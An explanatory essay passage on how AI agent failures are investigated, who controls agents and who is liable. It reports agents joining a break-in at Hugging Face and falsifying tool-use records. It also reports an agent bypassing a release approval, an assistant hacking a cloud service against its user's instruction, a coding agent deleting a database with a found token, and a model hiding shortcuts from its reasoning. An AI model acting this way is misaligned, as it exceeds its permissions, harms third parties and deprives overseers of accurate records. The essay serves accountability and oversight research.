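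### Running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished log. They want investigators to restore the agent to a point partway through the run, change one thing it has seen, and let it continue.

The retailer could restore its agent to the moment before it read the forged email, then run it 100 times with the original email and 100 times with the same email labeled as coming from outside the company. If the agent paid in 95 of the original runs and 10 of the labeled ones, the missing label would be an important cause. If it paid in 95 of each, the retailer would have to look for another cause. One run of each would prove little, because the model's outputs vary.

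Such experiments can also help explain an agent's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite one in which researchers showed models the same wrong claim, presented either as the model's own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on its apparent source. A log that doesn't record where text came from could therefore omit the fact that best explains what the agent did.

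A restored copy of an agent can behave differently from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then compared the restored copies with the original run. The copies diverged from it in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Repeating the replay would not have exposed the error, because the copies all agreed with one another. Once the researchers saved the position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

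Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs. Only 42 replays matched the originals under the declared settings, but 68 did when the random number generator was reset before each action. Most of the mismatches did not affect the outcome. When Liu and Lu compared only the database changes and test results, 66 replays matched under the declared settings and 70 matched with the resets. Investigators therefore need to decide in advance what has to match. In the retailer's case, the refund amounts would have to match, but the exact wording of an error message might not.

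Neither of these replays involved an AI model. In a real investigation, the model's output also varies between runs, and the company that operates the model may have changed or withdrawn it. Even when Chen and colleagues had working copies of the systems in TraceElephant, rerunning them raised accuracy in identifying the exact step only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Replay is the best way to test a suspected cause, but so far it has been much less useful for finding one.

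### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the refund agent had written "the warehouse says these orders are lost, so I should refund them", an investigator would have an apparent explanation. The text is a faithful record only if that reasoning actually led to the action, but it was at least written at the time of the decision, unlike an account the agent gives the next morning.

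Training can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful record of what it did. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. With the penalty, the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An investigator who relied on the reasoning would have missed the unmentioned ones. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

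*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a paper by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that draws on interviews with 25 experts, lists investigating incidents among the purposes of oversight. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. But AISI found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, so companies have good reason to keep it.

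A model's answer can also be a poor guide to the information it has processed. When Zheng and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen 7B, to find the decisive mistake in short logs, it named the right step at best 14.3% of the time. A simple statistical program that read the model's internal activity found it 47.6% of the time. The program was trained on examples with known answers, so its higher score doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

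Written reasoning is therefore most useful when an investigator can check it against other records. If the refund agent wrote that it had consulted the warehouse database, the log of tool calls would show that it had not. Reasoning that contained nothing suspicious would be only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Two incidents in 2026

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database, the live data its business runs on. Such a loss is comparatively easy to trace because it is hard to overlook and investigators can search the log for a single command. Determining who or what was responsible is harder. The agent may have misunderstood its task, but the command could succeed only because the agent had access to credentials that allowed it. Investigators would have to find out how the agent got that access, which may have resulted from a decision made long before the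 agent started.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was far harder to reconstruct. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Two researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

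The investigators could establish the order of events. The first message on the main board was posted on the evening of 8 July, and the attack was under way by 11 July. It ended on 13 July, more than four days after the first message, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. The board's last entries are from 19 July. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. These dates show how long the activity lasted, but not when anyone at OpenAI first noticed it. METR's remit did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked.

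The records existed all that time, but there were too many for people to read. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person almost five working weeks. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time reading at an ordinary pace.

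People could not have covered the material in six days, so METR left most of the reading to other AI agents, which it estimates used about $400,000 worth of computing. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They believe human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

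The records also had gaps. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own tool use. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but a more careful falsification might have escaped notice. The overall sequence of events is still well supported, because the investigators could match messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

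Attribution was difficult because so many agents contributed. One agent sent roughly 10% of the work assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But other agents were coordinating too, so the attack might have gone ahead without it. The test itself also contributed. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

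This kind of failure can occur without any mistake that meets the definition of decisive. Suppose two agents independently find the same password and either could use it to break in. Correcting either agent's action alone would not prevent the break-in, because the other would still get in. Neither mistake is decisive, even though both agents did something wrong. When hundreds of agents pursue the same aim, investigators may learn more by asking which shared condition made the attack possible, such as the impossible tasks or the agents' ability to communicate.

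The transcripts partly explain the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group. They seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored than in stealing its answers. Some discussed falsifying the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. This makes their reasoning more credible than if they had expected someone to judge them by it.

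According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR distinguishes finding out what happened from root-cause analysis, which would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. An investigation covering both could take weeks or months. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but checking whether this explained their behaviour was outside METR's remit. METR also could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

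OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It praised the company for sharing data and answering questions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to the terms and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. The objection is reasonable, since a company under investigation has an interest in limiting what investigators examine. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and a court could order the company to produce records that METR had to request.

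## Who controls an agent and who must answer for it

The attack in July ended when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. OpenAI was running the agents, but its officials did not notice the attack until after it was contained, according to a Reuters report that Lee and Lim cite. Most people would say OpenAI controlled the agents, yet they were stopped by Hugging Face, which had no authority over them. Bengio asked for clear accountability over who controls agents, but to apply that to a case like this, a business or a regulator first has to decide what "control" means.

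### Four meanings of control

Control over an AI agent can mean the authority to instruct it or the ability to stop it, shape its behaviour or foresee what it will do. An employer has some of each kind of control over a clerk. With an AI agent, these are often spread across several companies, as in the case of the retailer whose agent paid 400 fraudulent refunds.

| Meaning of control | Who had it in the refund case |
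|---|---|
| Authority to instruct | The retailer |
| Power to stop | The retailer, if anyone had been on duty; the payment company, which could refuse refunds; the model developer, if it runs the model on its own computers |
| Ability to shape behaviour | The model developer, through training; the system provider, which chose the tools and the kinds of limit a shop can set; for one night, the fraudster |
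| Ability to foresee | Nobody foresaw this fraud, though any of the companies could have expected fraud of some kind |

Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, relies on the authority to instruct. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) quotes the standard definition, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's right of control". A principal can have this right without using it, as the retailer did overnight while its staff were asleep.

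The power to stop an agent depends more on technology than on rights. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper that Singapore's IMDA published in May 2026, lists what each company in the chain does and doesn't control. For example, a model developer can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but not one who has downloaded a copy.

Users may not notice that somebody else is shaping an agent's behaviour. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who uses instructions the shopper never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share their revenue with the developer. The shopper tells the agent what to buy and can switch it off, so she would probably say that she controls it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for such hidden influence but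 should be adapted rather than abandoned.

Foresight is difficult because the companies that best understand how an agent is used have the least control over the model. IMDA's working group, which had more than 20 members from Singapore's legal community, observed that model developers have the most control over a model's basic tendencies but see little of how it is eventually used. In the refund case, the retailer knew what arrived in its inbox but couldn't retrain the model. Lee and Lim say that real control means knowing when to change the rules before something goes wrong. That takes both knowledge and power, and no single company in the refund case had enough of both.

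A register of AI agents would be more useful if it recorded who may instruct each agent, who can stop it and how quickly, and who can change its model, tools or hidden instructions, instead of naming only one "controller" per agent. Nobody can guarantee that they will foresee every problem, but a business can make someone responsible for looking.

### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition also applies to a retailer. The head of customer service would have to explain to the board why she left the nightly limit blank. The board could question her, judge her reasons and, if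 it found them inadequate, take the refund agent away from her.

Accountability differs from moral responsibility, which is about who deserves blame, and from liability, which is about who has a legal duty to put the harm right. The head of customer service is accountable for the blank limit even if she is blameless, perhaps because the system provider hid the setting on a page she had no reason to open. The retailer could owe a customer money even if nobody there behaved badly. The fraudster deserves the most blame but isn't accountable to anyone until the police find him.

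By Bovens's definition, METR's investigation of the July attack was a weak form of accountability. METR could question OpenAI's staff and publish its conclusions, but it could not impose any consequences beyond bad publicity, and OpenAI set some of the terms. The California court hearing the state's lawsuit is a much stronger forum.

### Whether an agent can be held accountable

Sanjay Gupta, Google's Asia-Pacific president, spoke at ATxSummit, as did Bengio. FutureCIO's *Continuous learning paramount as AI goes physical, agentic* (2026) paraphrases Gupta as saying that AI agents should be held accountable for their actions, as human employees are. IMDA's paper, published the same month, takes the opposite view that agents "cannot be meaningfully held accountable for harm". One member of the working group was from Google, although the members did not speak for their employers.

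The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gupta also said that organisations should monitor their agents and measure how well they perform. That is sensible, but it is a duty for the organisations. An agent can answer a forum's questions, though not always truthfully, but it has no salary, savings or reputation of its own to lose. The refund agent would go on as before unless the retailer switched it off or had it retrained, and either step would be a repair rather than a penalty.

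Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame and Defraud* goes further, suggesting that society may sometimes want to hold agents themselves responsible, once they have adapted to their surroundings so much that nobody can fully predict them. Waltermann, in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that legal responsibility is a social construct, so lawmakers could design it to cover AI agents alongside people and companies. She is right that nothing in the nature of law prevents this, since courts already fine companies, which aren't human either.

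In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders, such as a company's directors. The law can find these people, question them, prosecute them and replace them. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and making it a legal person would not supply one. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) summarises another paper that rejects legal personality for AI. That paper also rejects the view that AI systems are mere tools, but concludes that liability must ultimately rest with people or organisations.

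Companies may also blame their agents to protect themselves. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers since Kant have used it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. A company that blames an agent's "autonomous behaviour" means the engineers' sense but may benefit from the philosophers' sense. In September, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72% agreed, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). One panellist, Amit Shah of Instalily.ai, called the phrase "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused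 to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026).

Jones Walker, an American law firm, describes a paper by Gervais and Nay that separates an agent's legal status from the question of who its actions are attributed to. For example, a court can treat a refund issued by a retailer's agent as the retailer's own act without deciding the agent's legal status.

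### The argument for a responsibility gap

If agents can't answer for harm, it may seem obvious that some person always can. Andreas Matthias denied this long before today's agents existed. The argument of Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows, with the unstated steps filled in:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
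2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so its maker and operator cannot, in principle, predict it.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So unless society gives up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, some harm will occur for which nobody is responsible.

A hypothetical case in IMDA's paper shows why the argument is hard to dismiss. Alice uses a personal assistant agent that a company sells to the general public. She has told it to ask her before doing anything with serious consequences. She asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight, but the cloud service that stores her card details is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the service. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' data, which criminals use for identity theft. The agent's written reasoning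 shows that it considered the hack serious enough to ask Alice about, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might have filled up. The working group considered it possible that everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

One reply is that people are responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine. Some members of the group argued that agents' unpredictability is well known, and that their degree of autonomy is a design choice. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a company that gives it 1,000 tasks a day can expect about 36 serious mistakes a year, even though it can't know which tasks will go wrong. This is a good objection to the second premise, because the company can predict how often the agent will fail.

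The reply works less well for Alice, who has one agent and no statistics. It also shows only that somebody is responsible for taking the risk. If the risk was small, the purpose was worthwhile and the precautions were sensible, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the harm, just as a careful driver may not deserve blame for an accident.

Medsker and Virmani go too far when they argue that what looks like an agent's decision always comes from objectives and permissions that people chose. In the April 2026 database deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, the coding agent found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data. Somebody had left the token there, but Brinsa doesn't suggest that anybody chose to give it to the agent. People can be responsible for such an oversight, though usually less so than for a decision.

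Bengio's demand for accountability doesn't depend on finding someone to blame for every failure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in responsibility. They call the one Matthias described the culpability gap, in which no person can fairly be blamed. In the second, people may be unable to account for what they did with an AI system, and in the third, public bodies may be unable to account for it to citizens. In the fourth, designers and users don't see preventing harm as their job. There may well be a culpability gap in Alice's case, but the company that sold her the agent can still explain how it tested the product, answer the cloud service's questions and change the design.

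### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers would rather prevent responsibility gaps than argue about them afterwards. They have borrowed the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons. It requires more than a person's presence, and in 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

The tracking condition is that a system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The retailer's reason for paying refunds was that parcels were lost. The agent failed the condition because it looked only at the email, so it would have paid even if the parcels had arrived safely. A guardrail can limit harm without giving people meaningful control. A nightly cap, for example, would have reduced the loss, but the agent would still have paid the first 22 false claims. Checking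 the warehouse database would have made the agent's behaviour depend on whether the parcels were lost.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. In the refund case there may have been no such person. An engineer at the system provider knew that a forged email could fool the agent but knew nothing about this shop's inbox, while the head of customer service knew about the inbox but not about the weakness. A digital trail can lead an investigator to the person who set a limit, but finding her doesn't meet the condition if she didn't understand in March what the agent could do.

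Both conditions are matters of degree, and it is hard to verify what somebody understood. It is also debatable whose reasons count as relevant. Control makes it possible to hold people to account but doesn't ensure that their purposes are good. *Who May Command* (2026), from GARP, an association of risk managers, points out that a dictatorship's surveillance system may do exactly what the ruler wants.

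Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose something easier to check. They would sort tasks by risk, like a traffic light, and have the law list certain legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. A person would have to make each of those decisions, but might not understand it, like the clerk who approves hundreds of refunds without reading them.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when everything is predictable, simply because many people contributed. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that the more complex a system of people and technology is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the refund case, the model developer, the system provider and the retailer can each truthfully say that the others could have prevented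 most of the loss.

More than one company can be responsible for the same harm. If two night guards each assume that the other has locked the gate, both are at fault, and neither is less to blame because of the other's mistake. In practice, though, each company has a reason to wait for the others to explain themselves first, and the victim may give up before any of them does. Naming one person in advance to answer for the agent avoids this wait.

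But the person named may be the wrong one. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, lost control of the plane. Much of the public discussion was about their mistakes.

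SmarterArticles applies the idea to the employees whom companies name as owners of AI agents. It cites interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who ended up explaining and defending decisions that AI systems had made. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is. SmarterArticles also reports on a paper in the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility gradually disappears over the steps of an agent's work.

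A digital trail could make a moral crumple zone worse. Suppose the retailer had put a clerk on the night shift to approve each refund, with 90 seconds for each and no access to the warehouse database. The log would show her name 400 times but probably not who had designed her job, unless the retailer also recorded such decisions. A trail is fairer if it records managers' decisions as carefully as employees' approvals.

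Responsibility could also shift with control. The think tank interface proposes this for agents whose users have little control, citing Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. The principle is fair but harder to apply to agents, because a user can often change an agent's autonomy with a few clicks. Singapore's advice puts more of the burden on users. On 6 November, government agencies said that people remain responsible for how they use personal agents and may be liable for what the agents do, depending on the circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026). Alice might be liable even though she had told her agent to ask first.

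### One named owner for each agent

Many organisations are nevertheless likely to name owners, because it is simple and better than having nobody to call. The opinion article on Singapore Law Watch argues for a named human owner for every agent, and for the power to suspend an agent or revoke its access. It responded to the government's plan for a register of agents for its 150,000 public officers. Naming an owner means little, though, unless that person can do what *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* says delegation requires: specify the result, give the agent no more authority than it needs, monitor progress, check the output and remain accountable.

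**An owner may be unable to stop the agent.** A member of IMDA's working group described a real agent that had fixed a fault in a company's software. The head of engineering had to approve any release, but he was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval it needed to release the fix. The company had given him the right to approve releases, but its software did not enforce that right. At PocketOS, an owner who knew everything about the agent's instructions might still not have known about the token it found.

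Neely (2026), in *The Perp Walk*, suggests asking before deployment who can restrict an agent's tools and who can stop it, then testing whether the person named has that authority. The retailer could test this by phoning the owner at three in the morning and timing how long she takes to stop the agent. At one refund every 90 seconds, a ten-minute delay would cost about $300. If she doesn't have the password, the retailer should give it to her or name the manager who has it.

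**Agents from several firms.** Two programs can together cause a loss even when each has an owner. Singapore Courts describe a dispute between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, which traded there through its own software. Quoine failed to update some of its systems and lost access to outside market prices. B2C2's program then used an emergency price of ten bitcoin for one ether, and the two firms' systems made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

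The court upheld the trades. According to IMDA's paper, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the software, while a dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as a mistake. Named owners would have helped in this case, because each could have explained their own program and Quoine's could have explained the missed update. But these programs followed fixed rules. If two AI agents had negotiated the price, both owners might have been able to show that they gave sensible instructions, and neither would have been responsible for the negotiation itself. Someone therefore also has to be responsible for the place where agents interact. An exchange could, for example, give a named person the duty to halt trading when prices are absurd, although in this case the exchange's own neglect led to the faulty trades.

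If an employee sets up an agent to reorder stock and then leaves the company, the agent can go on ordering, and the company may not know that it exists. Akamai says that nearly half of companies' AI use bypasses their security systems, according to Techgoondu's *Businesses unleashing AI agents should prepare to answer for their actions* (2026). Akamai sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in the claim.

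Rajagopalan's history suggests a remedy. When a company's director dies, the company appoints another, because the duties belong to the post. A business can likewise make its head of purchasing, whoever that is, the owner of the ordering agent, and let the agent's authority expire unless the current head renews it. This doesn't work for an agent that a private person has left running on a rented computer, because there is no employer to appoint a successor. The firms that provide the agent's computing and payments could still cut it off, but that power doesn't make them answerable for what it has already done.

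Naming one owner is therefore worthwhile because it ensures that somebody answers the first question, but it is a poor way to decide who was to blame. A company that uses it for both will probably blame whoever is easiest to reach.

### Where delegation becomes loss of control

Simon Chesterman, the law professor scheduled to talk with Bengio at ATxSummit, was also a member of IMDA's working group. In October, Chesterman (2026) argued in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, but that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. He opened the piece with the July incident at OpenAI.

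All delegation gives up control on purpose, so the boundary between delegating control and losing it needs some care. The retailer used an agent so that nobody would have to decide each refund. GARP offers a usable test: a system is no longer under command if it can give itself new permissions or a new goal, hide how it reached a result, or keep running after someone revokes its authority. The refund agent did none of these. It made an expensive mistake with the powers it had been given, and anyone who woke up could have stopped it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke into systems they had no permission to enter, and some falsified records of their own tool use.

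By this test, loss of control doesn't have to be dramatic. Alice's agent gave itself access to a server to book a class, and the agent that released the software fix gave itself an approval it didn't have. The fix may have been good, but a business that judged only the result might overlook the evidence that its approval step didn't work.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) instead draws the boundary by how the user and the agent interact. In pure tool use, the agent carries out what the user wants. In collaborative planning, the two form a plan together, and in autonomous drift, the agent departs from what the user intended. These categories fit Alice's case well, since the hack was autonomous drift, but they fit the refund fraud less well because the agent followed the retailer's instruction while a third person deceived it.

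SmarterArticles mentions a proposal from a group at Harvard to sort agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, with liability falling on whoever controls the agent. That works for delegation, where someone still has control. Once an agent has escaped, the people who set it running can no longer answer for each thing it does, because they aren't directing it. They can still answer for what it could reach, who was watching it and how long they took to notice. In July, OpenAI had made its choices about access and monitoring before the first agent posted a message.

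## Who pays for harm, and whether liability makes firms careful

Liability, the legal duty to put harm right, compensates victims and may give businesses a financial reason to take care. Both effects depend on what a victim can prove, and so on what records exist, which is why liability bears on Bengio's call for digital trails.

### Three ways to claim for the refund fraud

The fraudster owes the retailer the $18,000 that the retailer's agent paid him, but the retailer has to find him to collect it. If it can't, its best hope is to recover the money from the system provider that built the agent.

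Under contract law, the provider has to keep its promises, so the retailer has a strong case if the provider promised that the agent would check every claim against the warehouse database. But under the provider's terms, the customer may bear the risk of unexpected actions by the agent. The terms may also cap the provider's liability at, say, three months' fees, or $600 at $200 a month. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), suggests that businesses review their contracts to cover unexpected actions, logging and the right to audit. A single shop can rarely negotiate such terms, though it may be able to choose a provider that offers them.

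A contract can also limit the damage directly. IMDA's paper on legal responsibility gives the example of a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week. The company could insist on a right to cancel any purchase within that week.

Contracts generally bind only the parties that made them. If the forged email had led the agent to charge 400 genuine customers $45 each, the customers could claim against the shop they bought from, but they generally couldn't enforce the system provider's promises to that shop.

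A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The retailer would argue that any competent provider expects forged emails. The provider would reply that the retailer left the nightly limit blank. A court could accept both arguments and divide the loss. If it held the retailer 40% responsible, the retailer would recover $10,800. The court might also decide that the contract already assigned this risk, and refuse to impose a separate duty.

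Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. The retailer wouldn't have to show that the provider had tested the agent badly, only that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. Lawmakers and courts have mostly reserved this rule for defective products and unusually dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868, water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the court held the reservoir's owner liable even though he had not been careless. Some members of IMDA's group thought that an agent's unexpected behaviour resembles the escaping water, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous. The comparison fits poorly for a refund agent and much better for one that can break into other people's computers.

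### Contracts that software makes

An agent can also agree to a bad bargain, and someone then has to decide whether it stands. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) was a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which lets a court undo a contract if one side made a mistake and the other side knew it. The majority found that B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the program.

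A programmer's knowledge is less useful for judging an AI agent, which may make choices that no programmer or user contemplated. IMDA's paper warns that whoever controls an agent could then escape liability by pointing out that it behaved unexpectedly. The dissenting judge's "reasonable trader" test prevents this but makes trade less certain, because nobody knows in advance what a court will find reasonable. It still seems the better rule for agents in cases of gross error. A court applying it would want a record of the prices each agent had received.

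### Singapore's discussion paper

On 13 May 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, asked an audience of judges and students whether the developer, the deploying company or the user should be accountable when an AI system causes harm. He said the country had to rethink its basic assumptions about liability (Ng, 2026, *Singapore’s laws and institutions must evolve and keep pace*). IMDA's working group had been discussing the same problem since March. Its members included academics, lawyers in private practice and employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, companies that might have to pay more under stricter rules. The member list includes no consumer organisation. The group considered only private law, mainly Singapore's, and made no specific policy recommendations.

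In the test case, Alice's AI assistant hacked into a cloud service to book a class. The cloud company and the customers who suffered identity theft want compensation. The assistant's seller has terms of use that forbid illegal activities, warn of unexpected actions and make users responsible for what the agent does.

Those terms bind Alice but not the victims, so the group turned to negligence, where the victims would have trouble at every stage. A court might agree that the harm was foreseeable, yet find the assistant's seller too distant from a stranger whose file leaked to owe that person a duty of care, because otherwise the seller would owe a duty to practically everyone. One argument for a duty is that companies intend their agents for use at scale and already have to patch them to keep them secure.

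If a duty of care existed, the victims would have to show that somebody had broken it. The group listed what each party might have had to do to meet that duty.

| Party | What reasonable care might have required | Why fault is hard to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclose its known weaknesses | It sees little of how people eventually use the model |
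| Maker of the tool that clicks and types for the agent | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended |
| Seller of the assistant | Test for unsafe actions, let users approve important steps and disclose remaining risks | No settled standard says how much testing is enough |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and watch what it does | She told it to ask, and watching it constantly would defeat its purpose |
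| Cloud company | Protect its servers, perhaps against agents in particular | It had taken the industry's standard precautions |

The group suggested holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Singapore's authorities have since asked more of such users. In an advisory of 6 November, they told people not to rely solely on chat instructions to limit an agent, because agents may not follow them consistently (Lee, 2026, *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*). They also told users to set permissions in the apps themselves and not to share credit card details, including in documents. Alice relied on a chat instruction and kept her card details in a document that the agent could open. A court could treat the advisory as evidence of what a careful user does, although it is not a statute.

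Causation is also uncertain because the agent's written reasoning shows that it set aside Alice's instruction, so a better instruction might have made no difference. This would help Alice if a court accepts the reasoning as a true account of why the agent acted, though the group doubted that courts could always do so.

Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than it may seem, because the law generally requires people to foresee the type of harm but not the exact way it comes about. A company might not foresee its trading agent stealing from other people's accounts, but it could certainly foresee financial losses. Likewise, the refund agent's provider needn't have foreseen a fake list of 400 lost parcels if it could have foreseen fraudulent refunds. Alice's case is harder, because hacking and identity theft are far from what anyone expects of a booking assistant.

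If everybody in the case had taken reasonable care, the victims would bear their own losses under negligence.

Victims would fare better under strict liability. They could claim compensation from any company in a defined group, and the companies would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Because the companies could argue over their shares for years, the law could require one of them to pay first. For example, the assistant's seller might pay the victims $30,000 at once and later recover half from the model developer.

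Some members feared that companies would stay out of a market where one mistake could spread widely and cost an unlimited amount. They also worried that users would become careless, and that developers would stop investing in safety if careful and careless companies were equally liable. The worry about developers is weaker, because a careful company causes fewer accidents and so pays less, even if it is liable for every accident it causes.

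The fear of unlimited cost is more serious, and the group discussed several compromises. The law could apply strict liability only to high-risk uses or consumer products, cap the amount a firm owes, or cover only victims within one or two steps of the agent. The cloud company is one step from Alice's assistant, and the customers whose data leaked are two steps away. A one-step rule would therefore exclude the customers, who are the least able to protect themselves.

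### Three questions the group left open

The group wanted further study of how to divide responsibilities among the companies in the chain. One possibility is for model developers to guard against general risks and deployers against the risks of their own use. Each company would learn from standard disclosures what the others had done. A disclosure would help the retailer only if it were specific, such as "The agent does not verify who sent an email," rather than a general warning that agents can be unpredictable.

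Another open question is how to help people with little bargaining power. If every company uses its terms to pass the risk on, consumers end up with most of it. Hogan Lovells advises developers that such broad disclaimers may not hold up if challenged, and Singapore already restricts some of them by statute. The group's other suggestions include a quick and simple forum for disputes, and legal presumptions or record-keeping requirements to make claims easier to prove. For a customer who has lost $45, a cheap forum probably matters most, since hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for that sum.

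The group proposed no rule for losses that nobody could have foreseen, but listed considerations that might guide one, such as how clearly companies had disclosed the agent's limits, who profits from it, how reasonable it was to rely on it and whether anyone had insurance. Putting much of the loss on those who profit seems fair in Alice's case, because the seller can spread the cost over all its customers and the victims of identity theft gained nothing from her booking.

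### How records decide a case

Most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases involving agents, and they were more worried about proof. Some members doubted that anyone could find out what went wrong inside a trained model, because investigators would have to examine the training data as well as the code. Others replied that courts have always had to deal with difficult evidence.

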